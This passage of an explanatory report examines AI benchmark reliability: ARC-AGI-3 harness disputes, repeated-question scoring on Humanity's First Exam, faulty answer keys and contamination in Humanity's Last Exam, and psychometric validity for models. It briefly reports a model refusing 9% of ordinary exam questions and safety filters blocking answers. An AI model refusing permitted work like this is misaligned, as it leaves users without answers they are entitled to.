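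OpenAI replies that no test measures a model in isolation, because every harness, even a minimal one, involves choices about memory and prompting. It adds that customers use the products with retained reasoning and compaction switched on, so testing without them measures a system that hardly anyone uses.

The comparison with human players makes the foundation's position harder to defend. ARC Prize says that people and models received identical information and that neither had an advantage. That may be true of information about the games, but people also kept their memories. Someone who discovered on level 2 that a red square opens doors still knew it on level 5, and remembered why they had made their last move. The standard harness took this kind of memory away from the models by discarding their private reasoning between turns. Its opening prompt told the model that its reply would be carried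 to the next turn, but not that its reasoning would be lost.

The comparison also favored the models in one way, because the standard harness gave them an exact record of their recent moves, while the people had no scratch pad. In the clinical search game, young adults did better when they had such a record. Neither harness reproduces human memory, but the adapter comes closer on continuity of thought, which mattered most here. The same disagreement applies to GPT-5's zero for long-term memory, which depended on whether saved notes counted.

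The foundation could answer that deciding what to write down is itself a useful skill. Astra was good at it, and devised a compact shorthand for positions, rules and unfinished plans. But then the standard score combines two abilities, learning a game and keeping notes about it, and a low score doesn't show which one the model lacks.

OpenAI's argument has a different weakness, which is that settings explain why one model gets two scores but not why a newer model does better than an older one with the same harness. The next table includes results the foundation released on December 4, 2026, as reported by Faisal (2026) in *ARC Prize 2026*. A dash means that neither OpenAI nor Faisal gives a score for that combination.

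| Model | Standard harness | Retained reasoning and compaction, or another provider's equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

With the standard harness, the scores of OpenAI's models rose from 0.4% to 70.3% within the year. The largest jump, from 7.8% to 62.7%, took about two months. The newer models must have become better at learning the games, at keeping notes, or at both. The scores in the right-hand column also support this. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored 38.3% on the easier public games, and Astra scored 98.6% on the harder ones. OpenAI's July harness and the foundation's adapter may differ in detail, but a 60-point gap is too large for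 that to explain.

So the low scores of early 2026 came partly from the harness, which lacked something the deployed products had, and partly from the models, which were much weaker at these games than later ones. The change in settings raised Sol's score on the public games by 25 points. Finding how much each cause contributed to GPT-5.5's 0.4% would require running that model with both harnesses.

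After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the scores came from different test conditions. This comparison credits the new model with the adapter's effect as well as its own. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet had made the same comparison, and gives 62.7% against 7.8% as the fair one. The article's title overstates the adapter's role, since the adapter had a much smaller effect on Sol's score.

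A single interface also disadvantages some models more than others. Discarding private reasoning should hurt a model that does most of its thinking in private more than one that writes its thoughts in its replies. In the December results, the difference between the two harnesses was 30 points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 48 for Gemini 4 Argon. Claude Fable 5.2 beat GPT-6.2 Astra by 11 points with the standard harness, but that doesn't establish which is better at learning games when both can keep their reasoning.

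There are still good reasons to keep the neutral test. Companies have an incentive to try different settings until they find one that makes their model look good, a practice that Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, two Stanford researchers quoted by TNW, call "benchmaxxing". Outsiders can also read a model's notes but not its retained reasoning. And with the adapters, the best models now score so close to 100% that the test barely separates them, while their standard scores still range from about 50% to 81%.

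In practice, the two sides have moved closer together. The technical paper predicted that the most useful ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside the companies' own systems, as happened with step-by-step reasoning. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, now accepts general settings that any customer can use but not harnesses made to beat the benchmark, according to Noqta, a technology company's blog. ARC Prize publishes both kinds of score and labels the harness on its leaderboard.

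### A solved test and the claim of AGI

GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, meaning it completed every level and, overall, matched or beat the human baseline for efficiency. The foundation does not regard this as proof of AGI, a position it took at the launch and repeated when GPT-6 Astra came within a tenth of a percentage point of 100%, because the games are small and closed. Each game has fixed rules, actions that always have the same effect, and a definite way to win, while much real work has none of these features.

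In April 2026, however, the foundation presented its human results as proof that AGI had not arrived, because people could learn the games and models could not. That argument no longer works, but this doesn't show that AGI has arrived, since a system could learn these games as efficiently as people and still lack other abilities. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the perfect score alongside users' complaints about the model's failures elsewhere.

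ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027. It will test whether a system can come up with new ideas, which the foundation thinks ARC-AGI-3 did not require.

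## Asking easy questions again and again

GPT-6.2 Astra's perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 shows that it can do something hard, but not how often it makes mistakes on something easy. Humanity's First Exam, the test with the picture of coffee mugs, tries to measure that by asking a model each question six times and adding close variants of it. Kelly and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere in Google released the exam on November 24, 2026.

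### Families of four questions

The exam has 544 prompts in 20 categories, such as counting objects, reading text in images, sorting lists and following formatting instructions. An image comes with 316 of the prompts, and the other 228 are text only. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants that need the same skill. In one family, every picture contains words written in letters of several colors. One prompt asks for the color of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and another for the color of every vowel in a phrase.

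Eighteen models answered each prompt six times, giving 3,264 answers per model. Each answer was a single reply, made without tools such as internet search or code.

If a model gets *c* of its six answers to a prompt right, its scores for that prompt are:

pass@1 = *c* / 6

pass@4 = 1 − C(6 − *c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

pass^4 = C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and it is zero when *a* is smaller than *b*. If four of the six answers are drawn at random, pass@4 is the chance that at least one is right, and pass^4 is the chance that all four are. A model with five right answers out of six scores 83% on pass@1 and 100% on pass@4. It scores only 33% on pass^4, because five of the 15 possible draws leave out the wrong answer.

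The family scores use four answers to each of the four prompts, or 16 in all:

family pass@4 = 1 − the product of (1 − pass@4) over the four prompts

family pass^4 = the product of pass^4 over the four prompts

Family pass@4 is therefore the chance that at least one of 16 answers is right, and family pass^4 is the chance that all 16 are right. The exam's main result is the average family pass^4 over all 136 families.

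The top five models scored 96% to 98% on a single try and 100% on family pass@4, but they averaged 85.8% on family pass^4. The table shows those five and two others, with all figures in percent. The fifth column is calculated from pass@1, assuming that every try has the same chance of success and that errors are independent.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass^4 | 16 out of 16 if errors were independent | Actual family pass^4 |
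|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 97.9 | 97.5 | 70 | 92.4 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 65 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8 | 97.9 | 95.6 | 59 | 85.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8 | 98.0 | 94.9 | 59 | 83.4 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 97.0 | 93.8 | 49 | 80.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 95.3 | 91.5 | 34 | 73.7 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 83.6 | 52.6 | under 1 | 18.6 |

With only 136 families, each family is worth 0.7 points, and the margins of error for the top five models run from about 4 to 6 points. The order of the second, third and fourth models could easily be due to chance.

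### Errors that fall on the same prompts

A drop from about 97% to about 86% is smaller than random slips would produce. If each try had an independent 98% chance of success, a model would get 16 in a row 72% of the time (0.98^16). At 96%, it would do so 52% of the time. Family pass^4 also requires 16 successes, and drawing four answers from six gives the same result on average as four fresh tries, so the comparison is fair. All of the top five scored far above these figures, so their errors must cluster rather than occur at random.

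GPT-6.2 Astra gave about 73 wrong answers, most of them on the same few prompts. Its pass@4 of 97.9% implies that it failed about 11 prompts on every try or nearly every try, and those prompts account for roughly nine-tenths of its errors. This is very close to the result if the model had failed the same prompts all six times, which would have confined the errors to 12 or 13 prompts. Errors scattered at random would have landed in about 57 of the 136 families.

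Failures cluster mostly by prompt and hardly at all by family. If its errors were independent, Gemini 4 Carbon would have had a family pass^4 of 49%. If we use its actual pass^4 of 93.8% for a single prompt, but still treat the four prompts in a family as independent, the expected score rises to 77% (0.938^4). The actual score was 80.5%. Repeated failures on the same prompt therefore explain about 29 of the 32 points between 49% and 80.5%, and a tendency for related prompts to fail together explains the other three.

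### Inconsistency or a missing ability

Kelly and colleagues conclude that frontier models rarely fail easy tasks for lack of ability, because the top models solved nearly every family at least once. But one success in 16 tries at four different questions is a very low bar. A model that always solves three of the questions and never solves the fourth scores 100% on family pass@4 and zero on family pass^4. The researchers call the difference between the two scores the Family Reliability Gap, although this model would get the same result every time it tried a given question.

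The scores for single prompts are a better guide. If all the errors came from inconsistency, giving a model four tries instead of one would remove nearly all of them. For 17 of the 18 models, it removed only 29% to 48% of failures, and for GPT-6.2 Astra about 5%. In the researchers' own breakdown, on average, about half of the shortfall in family pass^4 came from prompts that a model failed six times out of six, and half from prompts with mixed results. Inconsistency is a cause of low scores on this exam, but in the best model it had almost disappeared, leaving questions that the model reliably got wrong.

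These failures don't look like a general lack of ability either. A model that couldn't count should fail all four counting prompts in a family. But among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one prompt. Different models also tended to fail the same prompt. In one family about spatial relationships, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, with 78 failures in 108 tries, while the other three prompts produced 11 failures in total. The most likely explanation is that the models have the skill but fail to apply it when a particular detail interferes, such as keys that overlap on a ring. An incorrect reference answer could produce the same pattern, although the researchers had checked this family by hand.

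Some failures came from outside the model. Safety filters blocked 1.6% of Claude Opus 5.5's replies, which lowered its family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0% because one blocked reply can make a whole family count as failed. To account for such outside causes, *ReasonBENCH* (2025), which tests how much results change between runs, measures the variation of the whole system, including the software that reads and grades the answers.

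### Extra reasoning and pictures

Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers. The most common cause was misjudging a position, direction or path in an image, at 31%, ahead of miscounting. In 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, its answer was off by only one or had only one wrong element.

Claude Fable 5.2 produced these shares by reading one wrong answer for each failed combination of model and prompt and assigning it a cause. A second judge, Gemini 4 Carbon, chose the same cause 84% of the time and put the visual share at 72%. Both judges were also among the models tested, but their close agreement makes a large bias in the visual share unlikely.

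Since 58% of the prompts include an image, some of that 73% is due to the mix of prompts in the exam. Comparing scores on the two kinds of prompt avoids this problem. The top nine models had a family pass^4 of 83% to 97% on text-only prompts and 64% to 89% on prompts with images. Across models, the gap ranged from 8 points for GPT-6.2 Astra to 46 for Claude Fable 5.1.

Extra reasoning helped much less on vision tasks than on mathematical and rule-following tasks. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort increased its family pass^4 from 55% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 67% to 70% on vision tasks. Averaged over the 18 models, more effort added 28.5 points on prompts with strict instructions and 1.9 on counting objects. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's vision score fell from 62% to 48% with more effort, though some of that drop may be chance because there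 were only 51 vision families.

One plausible reason is that a model can reread a written instruction and check its steps, whereas reasoning that starts from a misread picture builds on the mistake. The exam as a whole still requires some reasoning. Gemini 3.6 Flash had a family pass^4 of 8% without reasoning, 37% at low effort and 45% at high effort.

### Questions chosen because a model had failed them

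These figures don't measure how often models get easy questions wrong in general, because Kelly and colleagues selected questions that models had answered wrongly. They collected examples of silly AI mistakes shared on social media, then wrote new questions of the same kinds. They put each question four times to five models available in the spring of 2026: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and the small, fast Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. They kept a question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong and the failure looked absurd in a model that was otherwise so capable.

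The researchers put the variants through a similar filter, with two more models added to the panel. Each family then had one extra variant, so they dropped the one that a quality check had flagged or, if none had been flagged, the one that was easiest for the models.

Such a filter can greatly raise the error rate. If models always answered 980 of 1,000 easy questions correctly and got the other 20 wrong half the time, their overall error rate would be 1%. The filter would keep practically all of the 20 and none of the 980, so the error rate on the exam would be 50%. Real errors are less neatly divided, but the exam's results show that they cluster strongly, and selection has the largest effect when they do. GPT-6.2 Astra's error rate on ordinary easy questions is probably well below the 2.2% it had here.

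This filter was less strict than the one for Humanity's Last Exam, because it admitted a question if a weak model failed it just once, even if the other models always solved it.

The filter also affected models unequally. It selected questions that the panel's models got wrong, so GPT-5.5, which was on the panel, scored lower on a single try (84.5%) than it would have on questions chosen without it. Sixteen of the 18 models in the main results came out after the researchers had finished collecting questions. The improvement from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 97.8% therefore looks larger than it was. Comparisons among the newer models are more reliable, though a model that shares weaknesses with its predecessors on the panel may still be at a disadvantage.

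The mix of topics is a second reason not to read the average as everyday reliability. The exam has 12 families on counting objects, two on logical deduction and none on calculating dates, because no date question survived the checks. Users meet tasks in very different proportions. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) analyses this mismatch by simplifying a model's knowledge to a line with gaps in it, where the average uncertainty inside a gap of length *X* is *X*/6. If there are two gaps, of lengths 1 and 3, a benchmark that counts each gap once gives an average uncertainty of (1/6 + 3/6) / 2, or 0.33. A user who lands in a gap at random is three times as likely to land in the longer one, so the average uncertainty for users is ¼ × 1/6 + ¾ × 3/6, or 0.42.

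In that example, the benchmark makes the model look better than users find it, whereas choosing questions because models fail them makes models look worse. However, the First Exam establishes that frontier models of November 2026 still had repeatable failures, mostly visual, on questions that take a person about a minute.

Later versions will have the same limitation. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Google is running a public contest until December 15, 2026 for everyday questions that current models still get wrong. If winning questions enter the exam and scores fall, that won't mean models have become less reliable.

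### People slip on different questions

Four people tried each of the 315 original questions that had passed the model filter, using only pen and paper or a plain notepad. They got 80.3% right. The researchers then removed every question that fewer than three of the four had solved. People averaged 90.8% on the 136 questions that ended up in the exam.

Twelve of the 18 models did better than that on a single try, although their averages include variants that people never saw. The selection favored people, because it kept questions that most of them had solved and at least one model had failed. If errors were independent, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. This isn't an estimate of human reliability, because people's errors presumably cluster too and nobody asked them the same question repeatedly. But the exam provides no evidence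 that people are more reliable than the best models on these questions overall.

People and models find different things hard. People got 76% of the mathematical and rule-following questions right and 84% of the vision questions. Models got 98% and 83%, on the smaller set of questions that passed the later checks. Across 19 categories, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. The human errors were often lapses of attention. For example, three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

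The way questions were selected may have caused part of this reversal. A question writer may need a long or tricky logic puzzle to make a model fail, and such a puzzle is also harder for people, whereas a cluttered picture can make a model fail without being tricky. Still, even within the final set, models did no better on questions that more people had solved. They averaged 89% on the questions all four people had solved and 93% on those only three had solved.

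### Rewording and repetition in other tests

In the First Exam, variants were about as hard as the original questions. Across the top 12 models, pass^4 on the two differed by at most 4.5 points, so changing the wording or layout did not lower scores in general, although the particular prompt did matter.

*FormInv* (2026) tested nine models on reworded mathematical problems and found that they were less consistent on harder problems. A model's accuracy was closely linked to its consistency across wordings on theorems where accuracy ranged from 86% to 96%, but the link disappeared on harder theorems, where accuracy ranged from 38% to 81%. Consistency on easy problems may therefore be a poor guide to consistency on hard ones.

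The two tests gave different results on whether reasoning helps with easier questions. In *FormInv*, reasoning made no systematic difference on the easier theorems, though the two reasoning models were the most consistent of the nine on the harder ones. The First Exam found large gains from reasoning on easy text questions. The First Exam's evidence is stronger because it compared the same model at different levels of effort, while *FormInv* compared different models.

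*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps. It found that their reliability had improved more slowly than their accuracy, including in reasoning models, and that some models were much more sensitive than others to superficial rewording of their instructions. On repeated runs, the agents tended to choose similar kinds of action but in a different order.

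## Checking the questions, answer keys and grading

Asking a question repeatedly shows how consistently a model answers it, but not whether the answer key is right. If the key is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer six times is marked wrong every time. Auditors have found many faulty keys in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in subjects from mathematics to the humanities.

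### How a filter for hard questions lets wrong keys through

For *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), contributors made about 70,000 attempts to write questions that would defeat the leading models of the time, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. A question that required a short written answer passed only if every model tested got it wrong.

The filter compared the models' answers with the contributor's own key. When the key was wrong, a model that answered correctly counted as having failed, so the question passed. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong keys, and at least one model solves 80% of the other 950. The filter keeps 190 questions with correct keys and nearly all of the 50 with wrong ones. The filter alone raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to about 21%. The First Exam countered the same weakness in its filter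 by having people solve the questions too.

Human review of Humanity's Last Exam was less thorough. Reviewers did not have to fully check a solution if doing so would take more than five minutes, a short time for a research-level question. A month after the launch, Scale AI, one of the organizers, offered rewards for reports of major errors, but many errors remained.

### Disputed answers in biology and chemistry

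In July 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for scientific research, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. Its literature-search agent and outside experts compared each official answer with published research. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that about 30% of the answers directly contradicted peer-reviewed work, about 50% had support, and about 20% depended on interpretation. Ríos attributes the errors to how the exam's makers selected questions. FutureHouse then released a smaller set of checked questions (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*).

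An answer key that conflicts with a published paper isn't necessarily wrong, since the paper could be mistaken or describe a different case. In Phan and colleagues' own check, experts disagreed with 15.4% of the answers across the exam, and with 18% in biology, chemistry and health. When they relied on one expert per question instead of several, the 18% rose to 25%. Much of the gap between their figure and FutureHouse's may therefore come from how many people had to agree before an answer counted as wrong. Even the lower figure is large compared with the gains of a few points that companies advertise on this test.

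### A corrected version of the exam

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its worked solution, and several models tried the question eight times. Staff experts then decided whether to keep it. Two independent teams proposed repairs for the faulty questions that looked fixable. The researchers kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain.

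The 73% includes many questions where only the worked solution was revised, which has no effect on a model's score, so it should not be read as the share of the exam's answer keys that are faulty. The uncertain questions include many in engineering and the humanities, where the auditors often could not settle whether the answer was right. Clear errors were more common in mathematics and in biology and medicine, where 37% and 38%, respectively, of the questions that failed the first check had an invalid answer.

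Some of the corrections are straightforward. One question described a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network running through the brainstem, and the auditors moved it to the midbrain, where that nerve originates. Another correction is more debatable. It concerns speculative decoding, a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. The question asked what share of tokens gets accepted when the same model does both jobs. The original key said less than 100%, because graphics processors introduce small numerical differences. The auditors changed it to exactly 100%, which follows from the formula:

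Acceptance rate = min(1, *P*(target) / *P*(draft)) = 1

The two probabilities are equal in theory, but an engineer could defend the original answer as a description of real hardware.

### What wrong keys do to a score

Suppose that a share *e* of the keys is wrong and that a model would get a share *a* of the questions right if all the keys were correct. If it never matches a wrong key, then:

Measured score = *a*(1 − *e*)

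With *a* = 90% and *e* = 10%, the measured score is 81%. The loss is *a* × *e*, so the same wrong keys lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's. A model with a true accuracy of 90% loses nine points, while a model at 30% loses three. The problem is worse when a test has a pass mark. The ten-ability battery requires more than 95% on a set of arithmetic problems, and even a perfect model would fail if 5% of the keys were wrong.

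Zhai and colleagues gave seven models the text-only questions before and after correction, so we can use their results to test the formula. The last two columns cover only the questions whose wording or answer they changed. All figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
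| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0 | 38.2 | 14.2 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9 | 29.0 | 8.3 | 43.1 |

The models matched the original key on 8% to 20% of the faulty questions, so the assumption that they never do is too strict. A model might guess what a badly worded question meant, make the same mistake as its author, or have seen the published answer. If *m* is the rate at which it matches the key on faulty questions, the formula becomes:

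Measured score = *a*(1 − *e*) + *m* × *e*

About a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault in the wording or the answer that the auditors thought worth fixing. This share is the table's gain on the whole exam divided by its gain on the changed questions, since only changed questions can affect the total. For GPT-5.2 it is 9.95 / 38.04, or 26%, and for the other models it is between 24% and 29%.

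Every model did better on the corrected questions than on the rest of the exam. GPT-5.2 got 52% of the corrected questions right and about 40% of the others, while Grok 4.1 Fast got 43% and about 24%. The filter would produce this pattern, because an easy question could get into the exam only if something was wrong with it, and correcting the key makes it easy again.

Part of the gain may come from how the errors were found. Models suggested some of the repairs, and repeated failure by strong models could prompt experts to recheck a question. The auditors would then be more likely to find wrong keys that lowered models' scores than wrong keys that models' answers happened to match. Experts made the final decisions, but the corrected scores may still be somewhat too high. The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, though Qwen gained about as much as the others.

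The corrections broke a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max-Thinking but otherwise left the ranking unchanged. They had a larger effect on calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28. Some of the apparent overconfidence came from models being sure of correct answers that the key marked wrong.

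### Grading and refusals

Even when the answer key is correct, a person or program has to decide whether each answer matches it. Humanity's Last Exam uses a language model as the grader because a correct answer can take several forms. 2√3 and 2*sqrt(3) are the same number, but a program that only compared text would mark one of them wrong. A grading model can also make mistakes, by accepting an answer that is nearly right or rejecting a correct one written in an unusual form.

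Refusals can make a larger difference. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the exam's questions and scored 53%. If every refusal was counted as wrong, Fable 5 got 58% of the questions it answered right. It scored 55.5% on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard, where an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, was used when it refused. Across several benchmarks, Fable 5 ranked at or near the top when Opus 4.8 was used for refused questions, and much lower when refusals counted as failures.

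### When the model has already seen the answers

Contamination has the opposite effect from a wrong key. It occurs when test questions, or close copies of them, are in a model's training data, so the model can recall answers it could not have worked out. If a model has memorized a share *c* of the answers and has a true accuracy of *a* on the rest, then:

Measured score = *a*(1 − *c*) + *c*

A model with a true accuracy of 50% scores 60% if it has memorized 20% of the answers. It also gets credit for repeating wrong answers from the key, so contamination can hide faults in the questions.

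The questions of Humanity's Last Exam are public, which makes contamination hard to rule out. Phan and colleagues removed questions that a model could answer by searching the web, and kept a separate set of questions private. A model that did much better on the public questions than on the private ones would probably have learned some of the public answers. Scores on the uncorrected exam could also reveal memorization. If 26% of the answer keys are faulty and a model matches those keys no more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did (about a fifth of the time), it would score at most about 79% (74% plus a fifth of 26%), even if it knew every correct answer. A score well above that would suggest that the model had memorized keys.

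Models that can search the web during the test may also find the answers there. When Anthropic tested Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model, it blocked sites known to discuss the exam, had Claude Opus 4.6 read every transcript, and marked any answer taken from such a site as wrong. An online summary of those tests, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives scores of 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them. Some of the difference may still come from copied answers the checks missed, although search and code are also legitimate research aids.

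The most direct way to measure contamination is to reword the questions or replace them with new ones. Rewording keeps the difficulty roughly constant, but a model may still benefit from having seen the originals. New questions avoid that risk but may be harder.

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, reports a test called ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. Models might have read about those vulnerabilities in training, so OpenAI built a new version from flaws dating from June to August 2026.

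| Model | ExploitBench | New version, June–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 100% | 39.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

Contamination could explain the falls of 61 and 73 points, but only if it was very widespread. If Sol's true accuracy on the old test was also 5.5%, it would have needed to memorize about 77% of the answers to score 78.5%. The new vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, and OpenAI gives no results from human experts that would show whether they are. So the drop is only an upper limit on the effect of contamination. The new version is better evidence of progress between the two models. Astra solved far more of the recent tasks than Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unreported vulnerabilities.

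### How much of the remaining gap faulty questions explain

On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, OpenAI reported 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra, 63.6% for Claude Opus 5, 63.8% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, so 65.0% may no longer be the highest score.

Rearranging the formula for faulty keys gives an estimate of what these models would score if every answer key were correct. The table uses two estimates of the share of faulty questions, the 15.4% that experts disputed in Phan and colleagues' check and the 26% implied by the corrected version. It assumes that a model matches the key on a fifth of the faulty questions and that, with correct keys, it would do as well on those questions as on the rest.

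| Model | Reported score | If 15.4% of questions are faulty | If 26% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% | 64% | 70% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% | 73% | 81% |

On these assumptions, faulty questions account for 7 to 13 of the 43 points Astra lost, and 8 to 16 of the 35 points Fable 5.1 lost. The share was smaller for older models. In Zhai and colleagues' results, correcting the exam recovered only 11% to 15% of the points each model had lost. As models improve, they make fewer real mistakes while the faulty answer keys stay the same, so the keys cause a growing share of the remaining errors.

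These estimates are rough. The 26% comes from text-only questions, while the full exam also includes images, and if the models memorized or looked up any answers, their true accuracy is lower than the table suggests. The 689 uncertain questions could also contain more wrong keys. If all 689 keys were wrong, more than half of the exam would be faulty, and a model with perfect knowledge would score about 57%, which is below Fable 5.1's score. So they can't all be wrong unless models match bad keys much more often than the table assumes.

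## Whether the tests measure the same abilities in models as in people

Even a test with a perfect answer key can measure one ability in people and a different one in a model. Digit span, for example, measures memory in people but mostly copying in a model that can still see the digits. That difference is easy to spot, but for most tests researchers have to look for such differences statistically, by comparing the pattern of scores across many people with the pattern across many models.

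### How psychologists connect a test to an ability

Psychologists can't observe an ability such as verbal comprehension directly, so they infer it from test scores. They propose an ability, write items that should depend on it, give the items to a sample of the people they want to measure, and check whether the answers vary together as the theory predicts. They drop or rewrite items that don't fit and try the revised test on new people.

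The check relies on factor analysis, which in its simplest form treats each score as:

Score = intercept + loading × ability + noise

The intercept is the expected score of someone with average ability, and the loading is how strongly the score depends on the ability. If scores and ability both have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two tests of the same ability is the product of their loadings. Two vocabulary tests with loadings of 0.8 and 0.7 should correlate at 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring a loading gives the share of the variation in scores that the ability explains, which is 64% for the first test and 49% for the second. If several puzzle tests correlate strongly with one another but only weakly with vocabulary, one ability can't explain all the scores, so the researchers add a second factor.

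The calculation groups the tests, and psychologists then name each group by looking at what its tests have in common. It can take a long time to show that a name is right. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the example of working memory. Researchers proposed in 1974 that it was distinct from short-term memory, and needed decades of experiments to establish that the two are connected but separate.

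In people, nearly all cognitive tests correlate positively, at 0.45 to 0.50 on average. A general factor typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores, according to research cited by Ilić and Gignac in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024). The same tests may not group together in the same way in AI models.

### Measurement invariance

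Before psychologists use a test on a new group, such as speakers of another language, they check it for measurement invariance. A test has this property if people with the same level of the ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. To check, researchers estimate the intercepts and loadings separately in each group and compare them.

Suppose we measure ability in standard deviations from the human average, and scores on a memory test follow these invented formulas, leaving out the noise:

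People: score = 50 + 10 × ability

Models: score = 90 + 2 × ability

A model with average human ability scores 90. Under the human formula, that score would place the model four standard deviations above average, higher than almost everyone. Leaving the digits in view could inflate scores in this way. The lower loading also makes models harder to tell apart. A model with an ability of 2 scores 94, only four points more than the model with average ability, while the same difference in ability between two people would be worth 20 points.

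Sühr and colleagues compared how people and GPT-4 answered a personality questionnaire. One item, which should reflect open-mindedness, asks whether respondents are inventive and find clever ways to do things. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60, so open-mindedness explained about 36% of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of a 2023 version of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25 and the share about 6%. Some of the same researchers had already argued, in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023), that nobody can assume a test that is valid for people is also valid for models.

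The GPT-4 result illustrates the method well but is weaker evidence about models. The human answers came from 470 different people, while the GPT-4 answers came from one model whose output varies at random. If one person filled in the questionnaire 100 times, most of the variation would also be noise. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a single model as a population is open to dispute. Their example also concerns personality, so it doesn't show whether tests of ability fail in the same way. Finding out would require scores from many different models.

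### A general factor in language models

Ilić and Gignac used scores available in March 2024 on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They started with 3,862 models and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. Every correlation among the 12 tests was positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. Both figures are higher than is usual in people.

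Ilić and Gignac sorted the 12 tests into four narrower abilities that CHC theory describes in people: reasoning, knowledge, reading and mathematics. The models' scores did not fit this structure. Ilić and Gignac found only one narrower group, which combined knowledge and reading. The scores on HellaSwag, which they had classed as a reasoning test, show part of the problem. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene.

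| Test | Ability Ilić and Gignac assigned it to | Correlation with HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous sentences) | Reading | 0.95 |
| Miscellaneous knowledge | Knowledge | 0.86 |
| US history | Reading | 0.82 |
| GSM8K (word problems) | Reasoning | 0.58 |
| Elementary mathematics (reasoning items) | Reasoning | 0.45 |

HellaSwag correlated less strongly with the other two reasoning tests than with tests of reading and knowledge, so the correlations alone would not group the three reasoning tests together. However, a floor effect probably lowered the two smallest correlations, because a test's scores can't correlate strongly with other scores when most models fail it. The median model scored under 9% on GSM8K and 31% on the elementary mathematics items, where guessing would score 25%.

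Ilić and Gignac called the general factor "artificial general ability" and left open whether it was intelligence or achievement. They define intelligence as the capacity to complete new tasks, and achievement as expertise gained from training on similar material. Correlations between test scores can't distinguish the two, because achievement could also produce them. Students from better schools, for example, tend to do better in every subject.

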